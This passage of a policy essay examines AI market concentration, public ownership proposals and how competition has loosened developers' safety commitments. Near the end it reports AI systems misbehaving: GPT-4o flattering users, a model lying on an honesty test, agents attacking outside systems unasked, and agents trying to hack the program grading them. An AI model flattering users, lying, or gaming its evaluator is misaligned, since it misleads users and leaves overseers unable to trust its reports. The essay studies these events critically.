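Senator Bernie Sanders's office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion. An annual payout of 5 per cent would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. It is unclear where the cash would come from. The fund would start with shares and no money, and the bill bars payments that would require it to sell those shares. It would then depend on dividends, which developers that lose billions a year are unlikely to pay.

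Other politicians and company heads are more open to public shareholding than to a 50 per cent stake. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) report in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking...* that Altman asked to meet Sanders and told him that he supported public shareholding, but not on that scale. Altman later floated a 5 per cent stake in each leading company, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake...*. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* that Trump, whose administration had already taken 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, said in October that he might take stakes in the two AI companies.

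### What a shared owner would do to the race

A fund with shares in every developer could slow the race, because it would lose money when one developer harmed another. The simple contest from earlier gives a sense of the size of the effect. Suppose that each board weighs its shareholders by how much they own, and that the private shareholders own no rivals. If the fund holds a fraction *w* of every company, a board counts a dollar lost by a rival as *w* dollars of its own. Working through the contest again gives:

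**risk = (V/L) × (n − 1)/n × (1 − w)/(1 + w(n − 1))**

With three firms and V/L at 0.2, the risk of catastrophe is 13.3 per cent without a fund. It falls to 3.3 per cent if the fund owns half of each firm, but only to 11.5 per cent if it owns a twentieth. So Altman's version would share some of the wealth but leave most of the risk from the race.

Sanders says that Americans must be able to slow AI down, but his bill makes this difficult. It bars the commission from voting its shares in competing companies in any way that coordinates, or has the effect of coordinating, their "competitive conduct". The commission could press each company separately to test for longer. A plan for all of them to delay their releases together would probably be illegal, although that is how a common owner could do most to slow the race. American Action Forum, a think tank that favours free markets, doubts that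 anyone could enforce the ban, because every representative would have the same goals. It considers this a danger to competition, but someone who fears a race to the bottom might hope the ban is unenforceable. Congress could resolve the conflict by adding an exception for safety agreements.

Schneier and his co-author expect shared ownership to have the opposite effect. If the public's income rises with Nvidia's share price, the public fund's managers will want Nvidia to sell more chips. They point to Norway, whose government fund owns large stakes in oil companies but does not seem to have made them greener. They think dependence on those companies has instead held the government back from acting on climate change. They also suspect that AI billionaires accept public shareholding because they expect friendlier policies in return. Schneier and his co-author would rather tax AI companies to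 share the wealth and build public models to influence the technology.

The bill partly addresses this by putting the representatives' public duties ahead of profit. But Congress would still set the rules for AI, and its members would know that a stricter rule might shrink every voter's cheque. This seems a more serious problem than the commissioners' motives.

### Running the whole service

Many American towns own their electricity network and sell power to residents without a private rival. The AI equivalent would be a public body that builds and runs all of a country's most capable models. Sitaraman and Pascal want public and private AI to coexist, but some of their arguments support going further. If a superintelligent system ever appears, they would prefer that officials in a closed, classified facility encounter it before company engineers do. Companies have commercial reasons to release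 a system without enough testing, while government has decades of experience guarding nuclear weapons and disease samples.

Full public operation would end the race between developers within the country, though foreign developers would still compete with the public one. Customers would lose the choice among AI models, which differ a great deal and change every few months, and a public monopoly would have less reason to improve its model or fix its faults. By comparison, a town's residents lose little by having only one electricity supplier, because electricity is much the same from any supplier.

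### Cost and staffing

Critics say that public AI would be too expensive and that government can't hire or build fast enough. Sitaraman and Pascal reply by citing the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme, the internet and Operation Warp Speed, which developed Covid vaccines. They also argue that government wastes money by contracting out its technical work, as in the failed launch of the Affordable Care Act website. Skilled public staff could build some systems and would know when a private supplier was overcharging.

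The strength of the cost objection depends on what the public model is for. Switzerland's Apertus shows that a small team can make a useful model for tens of millions of dollars. A laboratory that tried to match Anthropic would need computing on the scale of Colossus 1, which alone rents for $15 billion a year. The United States could afford this, but Apertus is no evidence that the spending would produce a leading model. Staffing is probably the harder problem, because leading developers can pay researchers far more than government salaries. Sitaraman and Pascal say that having to hire many technical people is "a feature, not a bug", which may be true but doesn't explain how to recruit them.

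### Political control

A government could slant the answers of a model it runs, and if it held board seats, it could reward friendly companies. American Action Forum expects firms that want contracts to worry more about their relationship with the White House than about having the best product. Under Sanders's bill, the president would choose the seven commissioners from lists supplied by the leaders of the House and Senate. Up to four commissioners, a majority, could belong to one party. The president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

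*Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?*, a post on the trade law site IELP Blog, objects that government shareholding might give control to a few officials rather than the public. Its author, usually sceptical of regulation, would prefer detailed laws for private companies. The bill would at least make the commission publish its votes every quarter, which private shareholders seldom do.

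Sitaraman and Pascal answer that private control has political risks too. They cite Elon Musk's control of Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukraine relied on in its war with Russia. Congress, courts and the press can hold a public agency to account more easily than they can a private owner. They admit that the American government has spied on civil rights leaders, and they want strict privacy rules and independent oversight for any public AI.

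Openness is another safeguard. The Apertus team publishes its training data and the charter of values behind the model's behaviour, so outsiders can check for political bias. Releasing a much more capable model this openly would be risky, because anyone who downloaded it could remove its protections against misuse.

### The state as another competitor

A public laboratory might also make the race worse. If it tried to lead, it would be a fourth firm in the simple contest, and the risk would rise from 13.3 to 15 per cent. If it stayed out of the race but competed away half of the winner's extra profit, the risk would fall to 6.7 per cent. But even a trailing public model could increase the risk if it were free and nearly as good as the second-best private model, because coming second would then earn very little and developers would have more reason to come first.

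Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public project can calm private developers if it is cautious. Sitaraman and Pascal want public AI to advance safety research, which they say private companies neglect. But they also want it to help the United States compete with China, and they call the effort a "sprint". An agency with both aims would be under pressure to hurry whenever a foreign rival announced a better model.

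Other governments are also building public AI. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) compares nine, including India, Japan, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, whose approaches range from paying private companies to provide AI to running public options. If the American government owned shares in AI companies, that could encourage more of this. The IELP Blog's author expects Europeans who already worry about depending on ChatGPT to worry more if the American government owned part of OpenAI. Todd Tucker, who supports public ownership, told him that it might lead people to prefer their own country's AI, but thought this was already happening to some degree.

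## Whether AI markets are natural monopolies

Utility regulation and public ownership are easier to defend in a natural monopoly, because competition there wastes money and somebody has to stop the only supplier from overcharging. Supporters of utility rules for AI don't depend entirely on this argument, because a supplier can favour its partners in any market with few alternatives. Narechania and Sitaraman describe parts of the AI supply chain as "monopolistic or oligopolistic", meaning dominated by one firm or a few. But natural monopoly is the traditional reason for controlling a company's prices, and some layers of the supply chain fit that description much better than others.

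### The cost test

Economists define a natural monopoly by its costs. Let C(Q) be the cost of producing a quantity Q in one firm, and suppose that *n* firms could instead share the work, producing q₁, q₂ and so on. The market is a natural monopoly if, however the firms divide the work:

**C(Q) < C(q₁) + C(q₂) + … + C(qₙ)**

This is the textbook definition, which Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Monopoly and Market Power* gives in words.

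Suppose that a model costs $5 billion to train and goes out of date after a year. In that year customers buy 10 billion units of a million tokens each, and running the model costs any firm $2 a unit. If one firm serves everyone, training adds $0.50 a unit, for a total of $2.50. Three equal firms that each train a model would together spend $10 billion more on training, which raises the total to $3.50 a unit. A regulator could let a single firm serve everyone and hold its price to $2.50.

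However, the cost test for a natural monopoly is easy to pass. Writing one novel costs less than writing three, but readers want more than one novelist. The cost comparison holds only if the firms sell the same product. If customers want three different AI models, a single firm would also have to train three, so it would save much less.

Competition can also be worth its extra cost. If an unregulated monopolist charged $6 a unit and three rivals charged $3.50, competition would save customers $25 billion a year. That money would come out of the monopolist's profits, so society as a whole gains only if better models and wider use are worth more than the $10 billion of extra training, or $1 a unit. In a market of 100 billion units, the threshold would be only 10 cents a unit. Knowledge Problem's *Economic Foundations* points out that growing demand or new technology can also end a natural monopoly.

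McNish (2026) argues that the standard concept of natural monopoly has come to describe something possible in theory but absent from the real world, and proposes a five-part test to replace it. On this view, a market could fail to meet the standard definition and still be a reasonable candidate for some utility rules.

### Early arguments about models

Narechania (2022), in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, compared machine learning applications with railways, electric grids and telephone networks. Training takes a lot of computing power and answering a query takes little, so the average cost of a query falls as use grows. He also expected the first application in a market to learn from its customers before any competitor could. But he made two concessions, which *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites against his conclusion. The first is that software costs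 little to develop compared with a power plant and an electric grid, so competition wastes less. The second is that firms with different products, such as song recommendation engines that work in different ways, might share a market.

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) applied the cost argument to models like GPT-4, which was then well ahead of its rivals. They predicted a strong tendency towards natural monopoly among the most capable models and intense competition among the rest, because only the leaders needed the scarcest researchers and the most computing power. They thought a single producer would be most efficient, since it would avoid duplicated training, but would have too much market power to go unregulated.

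Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk (2024) wrote a study of the question for the research organisation RAND. According to an outline on a diagram-sharing site, Coggle's *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, they used five criteria:

- whether firms sell the same product
- whether the cost per unit falls as output grows
- whether one firm can make several products more cheaply than separate firms can
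- whether a firm that leaves the market loses its investment
- whether the product becomes more valuable as more people use it

Models meet the three criteria about cost and investment fairly well. They meet the last one less well, because a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else joins, and it is debatable whether Claude and GPT are the same product.

By the time Korinek and Vipra (2024) updated their work in *Concentrating Intelligence*, sixteen laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4. Users who compared answers preferred the top-ranked model to the fourth-ranked one only 58 per cent of the time. Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding.

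The argument about customer data has weakened too. Goldstein and Salib point out that developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This depends more on well-designed problems than on records of what users typed. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026) also calls the fears about data overstated. Private data still helps in some fields, but it no longer looks like a reason to expect a single winner.

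### Shares, prices and entry

The best figures on market share come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. For *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) surveyed 495 people who make decisions about AI at American companies and checked the answers against published accounts where they could. They estimated how businesses divide their spending on model access:

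| Developer | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Google | 7% | 21% |
| All others | 31% | 12% |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google increased their combined market share from 69 to 88 per cent, leaving less for other companies, though defenders of competition can point out that OpenAI lost first place. The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* is further evidence of concentration, although its figures exclude Google because they cover only start-ups.

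The number of developers has still grown. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. It also tracks which developers offer the best quality available at some price. Two did so three years ago and eight do now, and a model usually keeps its place among the best for only a few months. Prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. Customers' bills may not have fallen, because a model that works alone on a long task uses far more tokens. If the price per token drops by 80 per cent and a task takes twenty times as many tokens, the task costs four times as much.

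Falling prices, which Goldstein and Salib treat as evidence against natural monopoly, are weaker evidence than they seem, because the theory predicts a price war at first. Firms with similar products cut prices towards running cost, so none recovers its training cost and some give up. Korinek and Vipra note that search engines, social networks and other platforms often went through years of fierce competition and heavy losses before a few survivors began to make large profits. They suspect that rising training costs helped push the start-up Inflection AI out of the race in 2024, when Microsoft hired most of its staff and paid $650 million for a licence. The growth from 9 developers to 47 suggests that no general retreat has begun, but a price war may still leave only a few survivors.

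Whether the market can support several firms depends largely on whether training costs grow faster than sales. In the earlier example, three firms charging $3.50 together earn $15 billion a year above their running costs, just enough to train three models at $5 billion each. If training a model came to cost $15 billion and sales stayed the same, only one firm could recover its costs at that price. If sales also tripled, all three could recover their costs.

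Korinek and Vipra report that spending on computing power to train the leading models has roughly tripled every year. According to Tully and colleagues, total business spending on generative AI grew 3.2-fold in 2025, but the category that includes model access only doubled. Developers also sell their own applications, which Tully and colleagues count separately, so these figures don't show whether developers' sales are growing as fast as their training spending.

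Goldstein and Salib think that training costs little relative to the size of the market. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion, while OpenAI expected 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion. This comparison understates fixed costs because it leaves out the research behind the model, which a firm also has to pay for before it sells anything. They acknowledge that the leading developers lose money, and attribute this mainly to spending on research and growth.

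Their better argument is that followers can catch up cheaply. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. At that rate, matching a $5 billion model would cost $625 million two years later. But if frontier spending kept tripling every year, the best model would cost $45 billion by then. A new company could therefore enter the market easily but find it very hard to lead, much as Vipra and Korinek predicted in 2023.

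### Chinese downloadable models

Most of the strongest models that anyone can download are Chinese. They limit what the leading developers can charge, because a company that runs one on rented computers doesn't have to recover the cost of training it. In the example, such a company could sell a unit for little more than the $2 running cost. If customers thought the leading model was worth $1.50 more per unit, the leader could charge up to $3.50 before they switched.

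American businesses were slow to adopt these models. Tully and colleagues found that downloadable models of all kinds accounted for 11 per cent of business use in 2025, down from 19 per cent a year earlier, and that Chinese ones accounted for only 1 per cent. Start-ups and independent programmers used them much more. Airbnb relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for features its customers use.

By November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees were alarmed at how far Chinese models had spread. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) describes their report, which found that start-ups and large companies, including Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, were adopting the models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the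 models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives.

The report gives no market share to replace the 1 per cent figure from 2025. Spending figures can also understate the effect of a free model, because a customer may threaten to switch to it to get a better price from OpenAI. A ban would weaken government contractors' threat to switch unless American downloadable models were about as good.

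Free downloadable models also need someone to keep paying for their training. Meta could afford to give its Llama models away because it earns its money from advertising, but it released no major new version between April 2025 and the end of that year, and downloadable models lost ground with American businesses. Chinese developers have filled much of the gap, but it is hard to predict whether they will continue, and American competition policy can't rely on them to do so.

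### Serial monopoly

Ramzanali and Rajan use "serial monopoly" to mean a market in which each new leader has a monopolist's advantages for some months. Goldstein and Salib largely agree that the market behaves this way, but they approve of it. They cite the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who found that firms innovate most when they face enough competition to keep improving but can still profit from their improvements.

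The example shows why a temporary lead might be useful. If every developer charged only the running cost of $2 per unit, none could pay for training. Customers buy 5 billion units in six months, so a leader that sold half of them at $4 each would earn $5 billion above its running costs. This is exactly enough to cover training the model, even if another developer then overtook it.

The AI market as a whole has been too competitive to call a monopoly. Even during OpenAI's early lead, half of business spending went to other suppliers, so customers always had alternatives. Prices also fell while the leading companies changed.

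The phrase fits software development better. Tully and colleagues estimate that Anthropic had 54 per cent of the market for models that write code in 2025, against 21 per cent for OpenAI, and that its models had led the coding rankings for about 18 months. They also found that customers would pay more for better coding performance. Menlo owns part of Anthropic, so it has reason to stress this lead, but the finding is consistent with Windsurf's loss of users after Anthropic cut it off. One supplier's decisions can therefore harm an application company even when the model market as a whole is competitive.

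### Could a leader pull away?

Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop" that could end this competition. A laboratory with better internal models can use them to write code and run experiments, so it builds its next model faster and extends its lead over rivals. They add that this works only if further progress doesn't get harder too quickly. At the extreme, a model that could improve itself without human help might leave every competitor behind.

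AI has probably begun to speed up its own development. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of this increase probably came from AI's help with research.

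Faster progress does not necessarily make a lead last longer. Suppose a follower reaches each stage six months after the leader. If the leader's pace rises from one step a month to two, the follower's pace rises in the same way six months later. The gap grows from six steps to twelve, but the follower is still six months behind. The delay would grow only if the leader had an advantage that the follower never gets, such as more computing power or methods that stay secret. Followers can also use the leader's released models in their own research, so a developer that kept its best model to itself would gain more from the loop.

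A six-month lead might be worth far more to customers than it is today if it meant a larger gap in capability, for example if the best model could run a company's research department and the second-best could not. The OECD lists self-improving AI among the risks to competition, along with selective access to the most capable models. However, its figures up to April 2026 show that leading models were overtaken within months.

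The market for AI models is currently an oligopoly with a changing leader, and the evidence that it is a natural monopoly is weak. This conclusion is less certain for the most capable models. If one developer pulled far ahead through AI research, its position would come more from superior knowledge than from the savings of training a model only once, so a price cap based on cost would be a poor remedy.

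### Cloud computing

The three largest cloud companies had 74 per cent of the world market in 2023, according to the OECD. Ali's more recent estimate is somewhat lower, though he may have defined the market differently. New companies face large upfront costs as well as customers' switching costs. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and forecasters expected them to spend $660 billion in 2026.

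These sums keep most companies out, but they don't make the cloud a natural monopoly. A second electricity network would duplicate the wires to the same houses, whereas a second data centre adds computing power that the first could not supply. A cloud company needs roughly twice as many chips to serve twice as many customers, and a rival would pay much the same for them. Large companies save on software and get better prices from suppliers, but the market is evidently big enough for several of them to have these advantages.

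SpaceX's arrival shows that a rich company can still enter the cloud market, though smaller ones may need help from a supplier. Vipra and Korinek mention that Nvidia gave the cloud company CoreWeave preferential access to its chips, which made the market more competitive but left CoreWeave dependent on Nvidia's goodwill. The cloud market is therefore concentrated, and its customers have more reason to worry about switching costs and conflicts of interest than about duplicated investment.

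### Chips

Nvidia has more market power than any cloud company or model developer. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for graphics processors in data centres. Its share of all AI chips is lower, because the estimate excludes Google's processors, which are of a different type but do the same work. Amazon and Microsoft are also designing their own chips, and AMD and Intel sell competing ones.

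Such competition had done little to reduce Nvidia's profits by late 2026. *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, 2026) reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion, or 56% of revenue. A chip shortage may explain part of this profit, since manufacturers need years to add capacity.

Nvidia's lead in AI chips comes more from its early start, its claim on scarce manufacturing capacity and the software that programmers have spent years writing for its chips than from the expense of design. Even if a rival had to spend $10 billion a year on research, that would be about 2 per cent of what Nvidia's customers now pay it annually, so design costs don't explain why there is only one dominant designer. Rivals could erode all of Nvidia's advantages, but they have not done so yet.

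ASML, which makes chip-printing machines, is probably the closest thing to a natural monopoly in the supply chain. Its machines took decades to develop, and a second company would have to repeat most of that work to share the handful of manufacturers that buy them.

### Applications

Applications are the easiest layer to enter. Tully and colleagues estimate that start-ups took 63 per cent of business spending on AI applications in 2025, up from 36 per cent the year before. At least 50 AI products were earning more than $100 million a year. The start-ups' share probably includes OpenAI and Anthropic, which also control the models, because the category covers ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude for Work.

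Cursor is a good example of successful entry. Microsoft's GitHub Copilot came first and had far more money behind it, but Cursor added useful features sooner and reached $200 million in revenue before hiring anyone to sell to large companies. Cursor could also offer Claude 3.5 Sonnet as soon as Anthropic released it, while Copilot's choice of models depended on Microsoft's partnerships.

Nothing about the cost of building an application suggests a natural monopoly. Microsoft and Google can bundle AI with the office software their customers already use, but Cursor beat a much larger rival, partly because it could buy the best model from whoever made it. Competition among applications will weaken if model developers stop selling to companies their rivals own, as OpenAI has decided to do with Cursor.

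## What AI companies have done under competitive pressure

Several developers now sell AI systems good enough to take customers from one another, so the industry has the close rivalry that the race models assume. Those models can't show whether this rivalry has made real companies less careful. The most direct evidence comes from the companies' safety frameworks, which are voluntary policies that list dangerous abilities an AI system might have and commit the developer to particular protections if testing finds them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks both take rivals' behaviour into account.

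### OpenAI's clause on its rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI rates a model "High" in one of these areas if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company has committed not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

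In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception to its safety requirements that lets it lower them if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the exception drew criticism.

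A sensible argument for the exception is that safeguards prevent less harm when attackers can switch to a rival's unprotected model. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards would stop 90 cyberattacks a year. If 85 of those attackers switched to an equally capable rival model, the safeguards would prevent only 5 attacks while still annoying honest customers with refusals.

This reasoning becomes a problem when several companies adopt it. Suppose one careless developer's protections rate 2 out of 10 and four careful developers' rate 8. If all four had OpenAI's clause, each could drop to 3 and still have stronger protections than the careless one. They could not go below 2 under the clause, but the least careful company would in effect set the standard for everyone.

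The clause shows that OpenAI thought a rival's conduct might one day justify weaker safeguards. It isn't evidence that OpenAI has weakened any, and OpenAI must announce such a change, so outsiders should hear about it. Under a less noticed part of the framework, OpenAI's safety group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose whenever it judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough. None of the clause's conditions apply to that judgement, so a rival's carelessness could affect a release without any announcement.

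### Anthropic's promise to pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in September 2023 to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The promise applied regardless of what other developers did, until Anthropic dropped it on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

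The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ widely for the most dangerous models. If a model could help a well-funded group create new biological weapons, Anthropic thinks its developer should have to argue convincingly that such groups could not misuse or steal it. Acting alone, Anthropic promises only to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying threats and make recommendations to policymakers.

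Anthropic still makes some commitments that depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic will do |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead in highly capable models | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it loses the lead |
| All its close competitors have strong protections | Match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
| One competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could afford | Try hard to match it, but not necessarily delay |

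None of these would make Anthropic wait if it were level with a careless rival, the situation that most worries people who fear a race to the bottom. The second commitment is more promising because, if every developer made it and could check on the others, all of them could test in full without falling behind. But Anthropic requires "strong evidence" that all its competitors are careful, and at present it would struggle to get any. Anthropic kept the appendix on competitors in version 3.4, which took effect in July.

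This is the best evidence that competition has weakened a safety commitment, because the company itself cited competition. Firstpost reported that the company told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* also cites Jared Kaplan's remark that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". The article covers findings by the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies.

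Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since finding a dangerous ability could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. But his account suggests that a strict promise by one company can make its test results less trustworthy, which is a reason to have someone else do the testing.

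Competition may not have been the cause, however, since a company that wants to escape a burdensome promise has an incentive to blame its competitors. Gallagher quotes a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies when they became inconvenient, because the investors paying for billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate delay. A developer without rivals would also have investors, though it could make them wait with less risk of losing the market. The promise had also become more burdensome, because in 2023 it concerned models that nobody had built, whereas by 2026 Anthropic could expect to have to keep it.

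Anthropic had loosened the policy before without mentioning competition. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying that three months left too little time to improve the tests. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders, saying that the relevant risks did not depend much on theft by employees.

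Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, blames AI companies for the race. He said in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that they had stalled regulation for years and could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. If he is right, competition explains why Anthropic could not keep its promise alone, but the industry is partly responsible for the lack of a rule that applies to every company.

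The new policy is also stricter in some ways. Anthropic must now publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and outside reviewers will publish their disagreements with some of these reports. Anthropic (2026) presented the policy as an improvement in transparency and accountability, but Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe the company broke its word. The public may now learn more about the risks Anthropic takes, but it has less assurance that the company will stop taking them.

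### Releases that strained the rules

Other developers kept their rules but released models in ways that arguably broke them. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a High rating for cybersecurity. Its framework requires safeguards against a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, before OpenAI uses a model with that rating widely inside the company. Gallagher reports that OpenAI conceded it might not appear to have met this requirement, but called the wording ambiguous and said the requirement applied only to models that can also work alone for long periods.

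The framework partly supports this reading, because its description of the danger mentions long-range autonomy. But the requirement itself contains no such exception. OpenAI also says it has no robust way to measure long-range autonomy, so under its own reading it could not be sure whether the rule applied.

 

Google released an upgraded "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 in the same month. It scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. Google had committed to running new risk evaluations whenever an update brought a material improvement. When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the older evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety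 documentation, and the Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had been running on this newer model.

xAI set itself a clear limit in August 2025, six months after its own deadline for doing so. It would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 per cent of the time, and said that the limit did not apply to a coding model.

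Gallagher sees competition as the common cause, since any company that slows down loses ground to the others. This is plausible, but there is no direct evidence that OpenAI, Google or xAI acted because of a rival's launch. Badly drafted rules could explain OpenAI's case, and xAI seems to have taken its own limit lightly. The New York Times also reported that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, a report that Basu (2026) calls explosive in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Competition may not be the cause here either, since executives at a company without competitors might also ignore a warning that would delay a product.

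Independent grades suggest that competition explains at most part of how AI companies handle safety. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ for their safety practices, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta grades in the D range. All five compete in much the same market, so something else must account for the differences. The grades can't show whether competition lowered all of them.

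### Less time for testing

The Decoder noted that OpenAI's new framework came shortly after reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews. The Financial Times had reported that some testers now got only days with a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. Its sources blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors.

OpenAI's framework offers a more innocent explanation for shorter testing. The company was releasing improved models more often, with less new training for each, and had automated many of its tests. A small update to a familiar model needs less testing than a new generation, and a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight. But automated tests mostly find the dangers someone thought to look for. One GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

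Competition also partly drives faster releases and automation, so these explanations are compatible. The number of days of testing would be more informative if we also knew the number of testers, the size of the update and the problems that remained when the model went on sale. Without that information, the reports are good evidence that testing got shorter but weaker evidence that it got worse.

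### A model that flattered its users

A quality failure in April 2025 is better documented. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users complained that it praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

OpenAI later said it had added a new signal to the model's training, based on whether users gave answers a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Training reinforces behaviour that scores well, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The new signal weakened the effect of other signals that had limited flattery. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but its formal evaluations looked good and users in a trial liked it, so the company launched the model.

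Buyers usually punish bad quality more easily than danger to other people. In this case, users' approval helped cause the problem, because someone who rates one answer at a time may not notice that the model always agrees. A company with no competitors could make the same mistake, since it would also want to know what users like. Competition probably made user approval a more tempting target, and it also gave OpenAI a reason to act quickly once people complained.

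### Evidence of restraint

Amodei argues that companies can also push one another to be more careful, which he calls a race to the top. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this works in recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

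The spread of safety frameworks gives his theory some support. Twelve frontier AI companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Gallagher cites. OpenAI's framework credits its rivals in footnotes. Its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and Meta's framework influenced which risks OpenAI chose to track.

Governments also deserve some credit for companies' safety frameworks, because the major American developers promised world leaders at a 2024 summit in Seoul that they would maintain them. Companies can also imitate each other in weakening their commitments. Ten months after OpenAI did something similar, Anthropic made some of its commitments depend on what its competitors do, though there is no evidence that it copied the idea.

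Government was behind much of the apparent restraint in the restricted releases of 2026. Forlini (2026) reports that officials worked with Anthropic to strengthen the security of its newest models before lifting the June export controls. The government also worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave officials early access to a cybersecurity model. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that by May officials had agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, as well as updated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. These cases show that competing developers will accept delays when officials press for them, but they provide little evidence of what the companies would have done on their own.

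Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a better test of what customers reward. In early 2026, the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department stopped using Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and SpaceX among the other companies that signed agreements with the Pentagon.

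Consumers sided with Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, and its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts within days. Its refusal therefore lost it one very large customer but attracted many small ones. The military still got AI from other suppliers, although OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. The rise in downloads is also weak evidence that consumers would reward less visible precautions, because the dispute was front-page news and few people would switch chatbots over a safety report published a week late.

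Defenders of competition can also point to more capable models and falling prices, including the 80 per cent drop in quality-adjusted prices that the OECD measured. These trends are strong evidence that buyers have benefited but weak evidence about safety, because a race to release models sooner would also produce both.

### The call to pace the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for his call on 12 September to slow AI development. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to, including some at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

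He proposed three steps:

- Each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of continuous access that employees have.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
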